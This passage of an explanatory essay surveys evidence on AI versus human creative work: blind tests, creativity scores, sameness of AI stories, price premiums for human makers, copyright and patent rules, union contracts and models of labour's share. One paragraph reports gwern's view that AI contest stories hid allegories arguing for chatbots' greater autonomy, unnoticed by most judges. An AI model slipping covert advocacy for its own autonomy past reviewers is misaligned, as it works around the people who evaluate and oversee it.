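Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist, ran a similar test with living authors. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025), he and three other novelists, who had sold about 15 million books between them, each wrote a very short fantasy story, and ChatGPT wrote four more. Between about 1,100 and 3,000 people voted on each story. Collectively, they correctly identified whether a human or AI wrote three of the eight stories, got three wrong and were undecided on two. ChatGPT's stories were rated higher on average, and one of them received the highest rating. The authors had done better overall in Lawrence's first test two years earlier. Lawrence warned that the test was not rigorous and that very short stories are not these authors' strength, since they normally write long series.

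### Longer works

Lawrence expected AI to do worse on longer work, and some evidence supports him. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) asked 15 avid readers to read excerpts of about 8,000 words, or 30 book pages, translated into English from Japanese, Polish and French. Each reader read both a professional translation and an AI one. They found the AI versions readable and hard to identify, but still preferred the human ones, which they praised as more natural and immersive. The AI's quality also varied more within a book, and a 450-word extract would often miss the weaker passages. Translation is also easier than writing a novel, since the author has already supplied the plot and characters.

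Drama scripts gave a similar result. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared short-drama scripts by people with scripts by an AI system with extra training in scriptwriting. Of 75 judgments, 47 favoured the human script, 21 favoured the AI's and 7 were ties. The human scripts had a wider lead over the same system without that training. The one professional screenwriter among the readers preferred the AI script in 9 of 15 pairs. The evidence is weak because there were only five readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, and any two readers agreed only about half the time.

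AI-written stories may have won a literary prize from judges who thought they were reading human work. On May 13, 2026, the Commonwealth Foundation announced the regional winners of its short story prize, and readers soon suspected that AI had written several of them, according to The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, reported in *ai is writing prize winning fiction* that it had found strong signs of AI in three of the five 2026 winners and one of the five from 2025. Independent economists put Pangram's rate of false alarms at 0.5% or lower. If that rate applied to these stories, three false alarms out of five would be very unlikely. A detector's result is not proof, though, and it reveals little about how much a writer contributed to the ideas.

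### Pictures and songs

Blind studies of images give much the same result as those of poetry. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, a study from 2024, viewers could not reliably tell AI images from human ones. They liked the AI images more and reported more positive emotions. Very empathetic people seemed slightly better at telling them apart, but even they did no better than chance. The researchers chose the human-made images themselves, and a different selection could have changed the result.

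*Melody or Machine* (2025) had listeners compare songs in pairs and ranked the songs' sources with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

| Source of the songs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Riffusion | 1106 |
| Udio, newer songs | 1093 |
| Human musicians | 1033 |
| Suno, newer songs | 1014 |
| Suno, from an earlier dataset | 902 |
| Udio, from an earlier dataset | 887 |

Riffusion's 73-point lead over the human musicians means that listeners would choose the Riffusion song about 60% of the time. They would choose the human song over one from the earlier Udio set about 70% of the time. The criteria included clarity and lack of distortion, so the ratings partly measure production quality, and a well-recorded song could beat a better-written one.

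Listeners can sometimes tell AI songs from human ones. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the AI song from a pair, using AI songs that Suno's customers had made. People did better when the two songs were similar, and their comments focused on the voices and on technical flaws. Such cues are likely to disappear as the models improve.

### What creativity tests measure

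People can prefer a work without finding it original. Psychologists' tests of originality predate AI, and most measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Human raters usually score the answers. Building a house with the brick would score low, and using it as a paperweight would score higher.

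Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that language models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a model at the low end would outscore about 69% of people, and one at the high end more than 99%. In large samples, though, the most creative people still outscored the models. Making models bigger may not close that gap quickly, since *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* found that each increase in size brings a smaller gain.

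Some of the models' lead comes from fluency, because a model can list 50 uses for a brick without tiring and many scoring methods give higher scores for more answers. The tests also rely on a handful of familiar objects, and a model may have read many lists of uses for a brick. Psychologists trust the tests because people who do well on them tend to achieve more in creative work. That could easily not be true of a model, which may be good at listing ideas but not at choosing one and developing it into a novel.

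Karim Jerbi, a psychologist at the University of Montreal, co-authored one of the comparisons, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues' *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026). He told Mackenzie (2025), for *How Will AI Affect the Arts?*, that for now only people can make truly original creative works, because AI is "to some extent stuck in the training data". He added that people also get their ideas from what they have seen and experienced, and that future models might compete with the most inventive people.

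### Better stories, less variety

Judges in blind comparisons see only one or two works at a time, so they cannot detect a problem that appears only across many works. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some people could get ideas from a language model before writing a short story. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more like one another than the stories people wrote alone.

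A small example shows how both can happen. Five people write stories from their own ideas, which are a shipwreck, a divorce, a stolen violin, a football match and a talking dog. Readers rate the stories 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10. Then an AI suggests two better ideas, a lighthouse keeper and a clockmaker. Three writers use the first and two use the second, and every story now gets a 7. In this example, a reader who already knows a plot gets only 2 points of enjoyment from another story that uses it.

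| | Own ideas | AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of a story read on its own | 5.2 | 7 |
| Different plots | 5 | 2 |
| Total enjoyment for someone who reads all five | 26 | 20 |

Every writer has improved, and someone who reads only one story is better off, but someone who reads all five is worse off. No writer has a reason to go back to the stolen violin, because a new reader would rate that story 5 instead of 7. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave the group worse off.

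Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and "librarian". The models differed little from one another.

AI-written stories repeat plots as well as names. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum in response to the same kind of prompt. The models' stories were consistently more alike, according to both human judges and automatic measures. The most advanced models in particular tended towards one generic story. It resembled individual human stories, but the models' stories together lacked the variety of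 a group of human authors. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) similarly found that popular Chinese models, when asked to continue the same novels, kept producing a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

### Whether the sameness can be removed

D K and Hatzel tried to get different plots by telling the models what to avoid and by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Neither changed the plots meaningfully.

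*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tried a narrower repair, changing how models pick characters' names so that the same ones come up less often. Three readers, one of them an author of the paper, then compared stories blind. They mostly found the new names more natural, but when they found one story more creative, it was the one with the original names 7 times out of 10. Both results could easily be chance, but they suggest that renaming the characters doesn't make a story more original.

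Training may be a better place to look, because the sameness seems to start there. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on examples of answers that people prefer. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse words are rare in published books and in the text that models first learn from, but appear in preference data that all current models have probably used. Lighthouse stories are a small minority even in that data, so a small amount of data can have a large influence on what models write. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared 1,389 very short stories from models at different stages of training, and also found that the later stages make the writing more predictable. But when the same models judged stories, their preferences barely shifted towards predictable ones.

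This weakens one argument for the view that originality stays human. Wolf expects a model to produce the most likely work, but the most likely story in everything people have written is not about a clockmaker called Elias. The sameness seems to come at least partly from how companies finish training their models, which they could change. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that $81 of extra training can remove the usual marks of AI prose. But each of their fine-tuned models imitated one existing author, and the researchers measured the quality of the passages, not the variety of the whole set. Fifty models trained on 50 authors would probably write more varied stories than one model does, but each would still be imitating an existing author.

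### Whether AI has started a style

It is an open question whether any AI work has started a style or genre that other artists then took up, and none of these studies was designed to answer it. Blind tests record people's first impressions of a work, and studies of sameness measure how alike works are without tracing who influenced whom. Answering the question would require identifying an AI work that did something new and showing that later artists followed it, as art historians have done for Picasso, Braque and Cubism.

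The nearest candidate so far is a theme rather than a style. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, quotes the writer gwern on a competition for stories written by AI. Gwern noticed that many entries could be read as hidden allegories about AI chatbots, usually about their powerlessness and the case for giving them more autonomy, which most of the judges had missed. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who had started reading the results wrote that they were "not slop" but not especially good either, and that the same is true of much human fiction.

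If gwern is right, the models were writing about a subject of their own that nobody had obviously asked for. But they may have converged on the same story, as models have done before, or gwern may have found a pattern in ambiguous texts. The subject would become a genre only if other writers, human or AI, took it up and developed it.

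## Whether buyers and laws insist on human makers

Buyers in a shop or gallery, unlike those in a blind test, often know or guess who made a work. If they pay more for the same picture or story when they believe a person made it, human makers could keep earning money even after AI matches the quality of their work. The best way to measure this premium is to have people spend real money on identical works labeled as made by a person or by AI. Laws and union contracts could also protect human makers, whatever buyers prefer.

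### One copy or many

The evidence Imas relies on begins with an experiment that did not involve AI. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, offered a custom T-shirt to 118 people in groups of four to eight. Each person wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a random price, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price. People had no reason to lie, because their offer decided whether they bought a shirt but not what they paid. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median offer from the others was $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone could buy.

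Imas's essay reports this doubling, but it is the most favourable way to state the result, since the average offer rose by nearly 50%. The essay also describes the participants as anonymous, but everyone in this experiment could see who had lost the chance to buy, which Imas and Madarász think may have enlarged the effect. In a later, anonymous online experiment, 100 people made offers for an art print, and the median offer rose by 50% when they knew that only 60 of them would be able to buy. That is still a large effect, since choosing the 60 at random gives no information about the print's quality.

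A third experiment used an auction to test why exclusion matters. When the experimenter barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids were about the same as when nobody was barred. Buyers seem to value having something that other people want and cannot get.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid on physical art prints described as made by a person or with AI, and as the only copy or one of many. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. But in the interview with Patel, Imas said that for AI prints it made no difference whether there was one copy or 500. Both accounts can be right only if the 21% gain was too uncertain to tell apart from zero. Either way, exclusivity added much less value to AI-made prints than to human-made ones.

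Suppose a print with many copies is worth $10 whoever made it. By the essay's figures, a one-of-a-kind print would be worth $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if AI did, a 19% premium for human work. Imas told Patel that the price of the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. The premium for unique human work is encouraging for painters and potters, but less so for novelists, recording musicians and game designers, who need to sell many copies of the same thing.

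### What a label does to ratings

Most experiments on labels ask people to rate a work instead of buying it. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* used 28 images, according to Columbia Business School. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, and half were made by AI in similar styles. People generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could. In one exercise, they valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less. Pictures labelled as a collaboration between a person and AI fell in between, so an artist who admits to using AI as an assistant may lose some of the premium.

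The effect on writing is much smaller. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers rated the same ChatGPT-written text 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI was involved. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the drop in ratings.

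Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, tested 254 people with two very short stories, both written by Claude. Some readers saw the name of an invented American writer above the story, some saw Claude's name, and some saw no name.

| Label | Average rating (out of 7) | Typical guess at how long the story took to write |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
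| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in ratings could easily be chance, and the stories without a name were rated lowest, which is odd if an AI label puts readers off. But stories with the AI label were rated about 4% lower than those with the human one, and the experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size, so it does not contradict the 6.2% figure from the larger set of experiments.

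The guesses about time were too far apart to be due to chance. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, whatever the label. This fits Bowman's explanation in ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) that art is often beautiful because of the time and effort a person puts into it. The average also combined groups that responded differently. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while people who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

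Believing that people made a piece of music may raise listeners' ratings more than believing that AI made it lowers them. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who believed they were hearing film or game soundtracks gave an average liking score of 3.15, compared with 2.87 for those who believed the music was by AI and 2.89 for those who were told nothing. Some of the gain could come from prestige, since "soundtrack" may suggest a professional composer and a familiar film.

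### What people say and what they pay

People give up nothing when they rate a story, so in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) measured both ratings and what readers would give up to finish a story. GPT-4 wrote the story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same text, but half were told that ChatGPT had written it and the rest were left to believe that Brown had. The story stopped halfway, and to read the ending, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes copying out text.

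Readers who knew about ChatGPT's role rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, equivalent to a drop from the 50th to about the 39th percentile. They found it less authentic and less deserving of publication in a literary journal. But they offered only 0.2 cents less for the ending, on an average of about 18 cents. They were also willing to do almost the same amount of copying and spent about as long reading.

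Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for a human's story, and 1.5% said they would pay more for an AI's. The most common reason people gave for preferring human writing was that it was more meaningful, and many also mentioned writers' livelihoods. Among those who preferred human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but had no significant effect on what they offered to pay.

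The gap may arise partly because people can think less of a story and still want to know how it ends. The experiment also tested readers who were already halfway through, so it doesn't show how many would have refused to open a book with an AI label. And they paid in private, whereas some people may buy human-made things partly so that others will notice.

The prints experiment used real money and still found a premium, so people do sometimes pay for what they say they value. The difference is probably that a buyer can hang a unique print on the wall and connect it with one artist, whereas the ending of a story is the same text for everyone.

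### When the AI's work is better

These experiments mostly held the work constant. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used a market in small computer games to test what happens when the AI's product is also better. Human designers started from a plain game, such as one resembling Tetris, and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, trying out the game between rounds. For the AI's games, another model wrote one paragraph of ideas and the same coding agent built the game. The AI could not test or revise the result.

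Buyers then said how much they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. The researchers also recruited 180 people who worked in game development, graphic design or content creation. Buyers offered more for their games than for the amateurs', but less than for the AI's. They also rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished. Before seeing what the AI could do, both groups of designers had expected to beat it.

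Conlon and Schwardmann told only some buyers who had designed each game. The other buyers couldn't tell, giving the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human ones a 58% chance. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, while buyers who had been told offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money also made no difference.

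By rough arithmetic, buyers would have had to pay about 27% more for human games to raise their price from 37 cents to the AI's 47. A 6% premium, in line with the penalty on AI writing, would have raised it to 39 cents, and the 19% from the example of the prints would have raised it to 44. A preference as strong as the 62% in the art experiment would have let the human designers compete, but buyers showed nothing close to that once they were spending money.

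The result is a serious problem for the idea that people will pay for human involvement for its own sake, but it has limits. Buyers were told that a participant had designed the game "with an AI", which is a weak kind of human making. The designers were strangers, and nobody played for long. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about stars in music or books, whose fans follow a particular person. None of these experiments tested services such as nursing or live performance, on which Imas's wider argument mostly depends.

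### When nobody says who made it

Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess whether a person or AI made a work, because it has no reliable label. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed more than 11,000 readers 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. The typical reader identified 60% correctly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers and found that readers tended to believe a person had made their favourite picture. Readers called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for other readers judging the same pictures. The tendency was as strong for AI's pictures as for people's.

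Even the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art picked an AI-made favourite 47% of the time. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of readers picked an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people like a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. Their reanalysis of Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which readers rated each poem before guessing its author, suggests that liking at least partly comes first. Each extra point in a reader's rating, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that the reader would call the poem human.

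In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 34 people preferred an AI's calm track to a human composer's, and 32 of them thought the AI's track was the human one. So people who prefer human work can easily end up choosing AI work, and sellers have a reason not to disclose how it was made.

#### Books, pictures and songs

Sellers of AI-written books seem not to disclose that AI wrote them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that compared the full texts of 14,419 self-published novels with Amazon sales records. Books with a lot of AI-written text sold in commercial quantities and took top sales ranks from books with none, and not one of them disclosed the AI use. The study relied on software to detect AI text, so it will have misclassified some books. Dibia also cites an estimate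 that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text.

Dibia found that 4.4% of 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers complained that AI had written the book. The figure was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category. The complaints often went with shallow content, and some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars although half of its critical reviews said AI had written it. Readers therefore mark a book down for AI authorship mainly when the book is bad.

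Buyers of stock images care even less about the maker, since they usually need a picture for a blog post or a pamphlet. Goldberg and Lam (2025, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*) studied a platform that offers nearly 500 million images and videos. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that customers there chose AI images over human ones. This is the clearest evidence from a real market, but it comes from a product for which buyers were always least likely to pay more for human work.

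Streaming and sales figures do not prove that listeners either reject or accept AI music. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that about a third of the songs uploaded each day were entirely AI-made, but that they received only about 0.5% of plays. It judged that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, with bots playing songs to collect royalties. These figures are a year old, and most new songs by people also get very few plays, because listeners spend much of their time on artists they already know. Also in November 2025, a song by an AI act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. This is weak evidence that listeners accept AI music, because so few people now buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough to top the chart.

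Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art in early 2025. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) describes the criticism it drew from artists worried about the use of their work as training data. The sale still raised about $729,000. The works were sold under the names of human artists who had used AI, so buyers were still getting work with a human maker.

### Copyright

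US copyright protects only what a person has authored. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this by trying to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *Art, Culture & Law* (2026).

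Thaler was unusual in claiming that no human contributed to the work, since most works that involve AI also involve a person. A 2026 case comment on the ruling, in Harvard Art Law Review, is about these hybrid works. The Copyright Office addressed them in a January 2025 report. Mathur's *Recent Developments in AI, Art & Copyright* explains that the report kept human authorship as the basis of protection and set out when AI-assisted works can qualify. In the Office's view, writing a prompt is not enough, because the user does not control how the system carries it out. But people can hold copyright in their own text or drawings that remain visible in the result, in their creative changes to AI material, and in the way they select and arrange it.

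The threshold for copyrighting an arrangement is not high. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker repeatedly selected parts of an AI-generated picture, had the software replace them, and chose among the results. The registration covers the selection and arrangement but not the AI-generated pieces.

A publisher that used to pay a writer and an illustrator for a picture book could now keep the writer and have an editor choose and arrange AI illustrations. Copyright would protect the text and the arrangement, so a competitor could copy a single picture but not the book. For many publishers that would be enough protection, and the law would not stop them from replacing the illustrator. Copyright matters even less for a picture that a business needs only once, such as for a pamphlet.

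The rule does put some pressure on companies whose income depends on stopping copies. Mitch Daniels School of Management's *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026) warns that a publisher that has AI write a book may be unable to prevent competitors from copying it. This gives film studios and novel publishers a good reason to keep people involved, but one writer who substantially reworks an AI draft can satisfy the rule, even if a team used to do the work. Applicants are also supposed to tell the Office which parts AI made, but even experts struggle to recognise AI's work, so the Office depends largely on applicants' honesty.

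### Inventors

Patent law has a similar rule. Thaler also tried to patent inventions in the name of an AI system, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being. Guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite and lasting idea of the complete, working invention.

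This may be stricter than copyright law. An engineer who decides on a new valve and uses AI to work out the dimensions has clearly conceived it. A chemist who asks an AI for antibiotics and receives 24 finished molecules may not have conceived them, since the definite idea of each molecule came from the system. Courts have not yet settled many cases like this. In practice, the Office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and someone in a laboratory can nearly always point to a contribution.

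The rule also does not limit how many inventions one person can have. If AI lets a chemist develop fifty drugs instead of one, the chemist can be the named inventor of all fifty, provided they made a real contribution to each. The company needs a human inventor for every patent, but it may need far fewer inventors in total. A company can also keep its method secret instead of patenting it, although that is hard for a drug, which competitors can buy and analyse.

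### Writers' and actors' contracts

Union contracts can protect pay, which intellectual property law does not. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won limits on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. The contract bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. If a studio gives a writer AI-made material, it must say so, and the material cannot reduce the writer's fee or credit. A studio therefore cannot have AI write a first draft and then hire a person to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite, which removes much of the saving from using AI.

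The 2023 contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, generally between three and six depending on the length of the season. That clause does not mention AI, but it probably protects more jobs than the clauses that do, because it sets how many writers must be hired rather than which work is reserved for them. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *Art & Culture Law* (April 2026) reported that the Guild had reached a tentative four-year deal that included restrictions on AI.

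The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won terms on AI in a 2023 contract that ran until June 2026. Studios could make and use a digital copy of an actor only if the actor consented and was paid. To use a wholly synthetic performer who resembled nobody in particular, they had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The contract did not ban synthetic performers, so it gave actors more protection against being copied than against being replaced. Background actors are the most exposed to replacement, since audiences rarely know who they are.

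These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Most illustrators, novelists and stock photographers are freelancers with no such agreement, and neither union can do anything about a small company that makes an animated series with AI and puts it online. If audiences watched such series as readily as buyers chose the AI's games, studios that followed union terms would have higher costs than their competitors and would push to weaken those terms in the next negotiation.

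## Whether new machine-made goods crowd out human ones

The experiments with prints, stories and games compared human and AI versions of the same thing. In a richer economy, people would also choose between human services and products that nobody has invented yet. If AI can invent, it could keep coming up with things people would rather have than another concert, lesson or meal out, however much they enjoy those. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, makes this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a case for the opposite conclusion, in which people earn nearly all income even after machines can do everything.

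### How people could end up with nearly all the income

Some goods partly consist in a person's providing them. Trammell calls these human-intrinsic goods, and his standard example is a concert by human players, which a robot orchestra could not supply however well it played. Suppose people's wellbeing, u, depends on K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-intrinsic ones:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

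Because e^(−K) shrinks quickly towards zero as K grows, machine-made goods can add at most 10 to wellbeing, and human ones at most 1. These assumptions hardly favour human work. People could live well without it, and the first unit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much to them as the first unit of human ones.

In a market, the price of a good reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers, which here is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human ones. The number of people is limited, so L is fixed at 1. Spending on each kind of good is its price times its quantity. Machines need no human help in this example, so workers' total earnings equal the spending on human goods.

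| Machine-made goods (K) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human goods | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity cuts the value of another unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls. This is the same mechanism as in Jones and Tonetti's weak links, except that the scarce human work is something people enjoy rather than something production needs. Even if robots could build more robots without any human help, labour's share of income would still rise towards 100%.

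Richer people in this economy also spend a larger share of their budgets on human work. When K is 5, people with less than 38% of the average budget buy no human services. Somebody with an average budget spends 52% of it on them, and somebody with ten times the average spends 81%. Most standard growth models, like Restrepo's, cannot produce this pattern, which is partly why Trammell thinks they make a high labour share look less likely than it is.

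### Raising the ceiling

The formula puts a fixed ceiling of 10 on what machine-made goods can do for people. That is reasonable for a fixed list of goods. If you had a warehouse full of cars, clothes and fresh food, you would probably prefer one concert ticket to a second warehouse. But Trammell expects new varieties, meaning goods that did not exist before, to keep raising the ceiling. With N as the ceiling, the wellbeing that people get from machine-made goods becomes

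N(1 − e^(−K/N))

and one more unit is worth e^(−K/N). If invention raises N in step with K, that value stays at about 0.37 however many machine-made goods there are. Labour's share is then 1/(1 + K), which is 50% when K is 1, about 9% when K is 10 and 1% when K is 100.

The result depends on how fast the ceiling rises, but invention does not have to keep up with output. The same formula gives these shares when K is 100:

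| Ceiling on machine-made goods (N) | Labour's share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 1% |

New kinds of human services would do little to preserve labour's share, because the number of people who can provide them is still limited. Even if so many new services appeared that each extra hour of human work was worth as much as the first, labour's share would still be under 3% with K and N both at 100. For labour to keep a large share, an hour of a person's attention would have to become more valuable as machine-made goods improved.

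Trammell expects N to keep rising because it always has and because AI will be able to do the inventing. He adds that people cannot make up for a missing kind of good with large quantities of the old kinds. If ideas for new goods get harder to find, an economy would therefore spend a growing share of its income on research, perhaps eventually nearly all of it. Research has taken a growing share of income over time, while live music has not.

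What AI can create therefore directly affects what people are paid. If machines do the research, their owners receive the income from it. If the most original ideas keep coming from people, as Felin and Holweg expect, some of that income would go to human inventors, and labour's share of income need not vanish even if nobody cared whether a person or a machine played the violin.

### Singers and sodas

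Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who observe that people are getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, that nobody wants an unlimited number of yurts, and that singing a song takes as much work as ever. They might conclude that people will eventually spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of that income, because people invented cars, phones and many other things that no number of horses could replace.

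This is a good reason not to forecast spending from a fixed list of goods, but it is weaker evidence about work as a whole. People designed, built and sold the goods that kept singing's share small, so most of the income that singers missed out on went to other workers. Autor and colleagues found that new products have been a main source of new jobs. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* attributes labour's lasting share of income to demand moving to ever more sophisticated goods. Trammell's forecast requires new goods that people neither invent nor make, and there are none yet. He told Patel that capital receives only about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics, once you count everyone who worked on the parts and on the machines that made them.

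His other main example is a product that stays distinctive while its competitors multiply. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, even though the Coca-Cola Company can hold its supply at the most profitable level, which the world's workers cannot do. Over that time, competitors introduced new drinks instead of only making more 7Up. If 7Up had been Coke's only rival and its supply had grown without limit, another can of 7Up would have become nearly worthless and most soda spending would have gone to Coke. Competitors would have had even more reason to introduce new drinks if Coke had become very expensive.

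Sales of Coca-Cola Original may still have grown, because Americans now buy many times more soda than in 1940. If the market had grown fivefold, a fifth of it today would be worth twice as much as half of it was in 1940. Trammell's claim is likewise about labour's share, and he accepts that wages rise in the simplest models.

He also accepts that human work has been the great exception to his rule, since nobody has found good substitutes for haircuts, nursing or teaching. He thinks this is because human minds and hands have been far more capable than any machine, and he doubts that being human would protect workers once they lost that advantage. But he grants that it might, since perhaps no amount of money could produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi. If stars like Messi were the only workers machines couldn't replace, labour's share of income could stay above zero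 while most people's pay shrank to a tiny fraction of the economy.

### The cost of an hour

The main cost of many pleasures is the time they take, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965. To represent this, Trammell lets L stand for the fraction of people's time that they spend on human-intrinsic goods:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Time spent with a person is worth 1, and time spent with machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). With N at 2 and K at 1, machine-made goods are worth about 1.26, so people would do best to spend no time on human-intrinsic goods, even free ones. Trammell would pay not to watch most films, including many he would mildly enjoy. Similarly, rich people who prefer a self-driving Waymo would not take a ride with a human driver even if it were free.

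Other limits, such as appetite and space, work in the same way. A meal cooked by a person uses up appetite that could have gone to a tastier and healthier machine-made one, and a handmade chair takes up room that a machine-made one could have filled. This is worse than a falling share, because if people would not accept a human service even for free, its provider cannot earn anything. Trammell thinks wages could fall to zero for this reason.

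The argument is strongest for entertainment, where choosing one thing for the evening means giving up another. It is weaker for services that take the same time whether a person or a machine provides them, such as hearing a diagnosis or eating at a restaurant. If a doctor delivers an AI's diagnosis, as in the example Imas gave Patel, the patient gets the AI's accuracy and a person's company in the same hour. Childcare even saves parents time. Imas concedes that limited time matters, but thinks demand for human services could grow a great deal before reaching that limit.

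### Other things that stay scarce

Human attention would also compete for spending with things that AI did not invent. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products are all in limited supply, and could take a growing share of income for the same reason that human work could. Mining makes up 1.2% of the US economy, compared with 1.1% for arts, entertainment and recreation. Wages in those arts and leisure businesses make up less than 0.6% of the economy.

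People also buy some things to beat one another. If two companies both increase their advertising tenfold, neither gains much on the other, but either would fall behind if it stopped. Trammell calls these contest goods, and counts weapons, cybersecurity and legal services among them. The share of income spent on them need not fall as they become plentiful. It could even rise, for example if the side with the largest army was almost certain to win a war. It would fall if extra spending stopped making a difference, as when both sides in a lawsuit have excellent lawyers and the evidence decides the case.

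Imas expects the desire for status to support human work, because people always want what others cannot have. But people can also compete for status by owning sports teams or rocket companies, or by being richer than their rivals. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among people who compete this way, since they reinvest more of it.

### Taste against technology in the United States

The best evidence on which force has been stronger comes from *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023). It combines a survey of household spending with data on what industries buy from one another to estimate what share of each dollar a household spends becomes pay somewhere along the supply chain. In the 2018 version, that share was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. Economic growth should therefore raise labour's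 share of income, because it lets people spend as richer households do.

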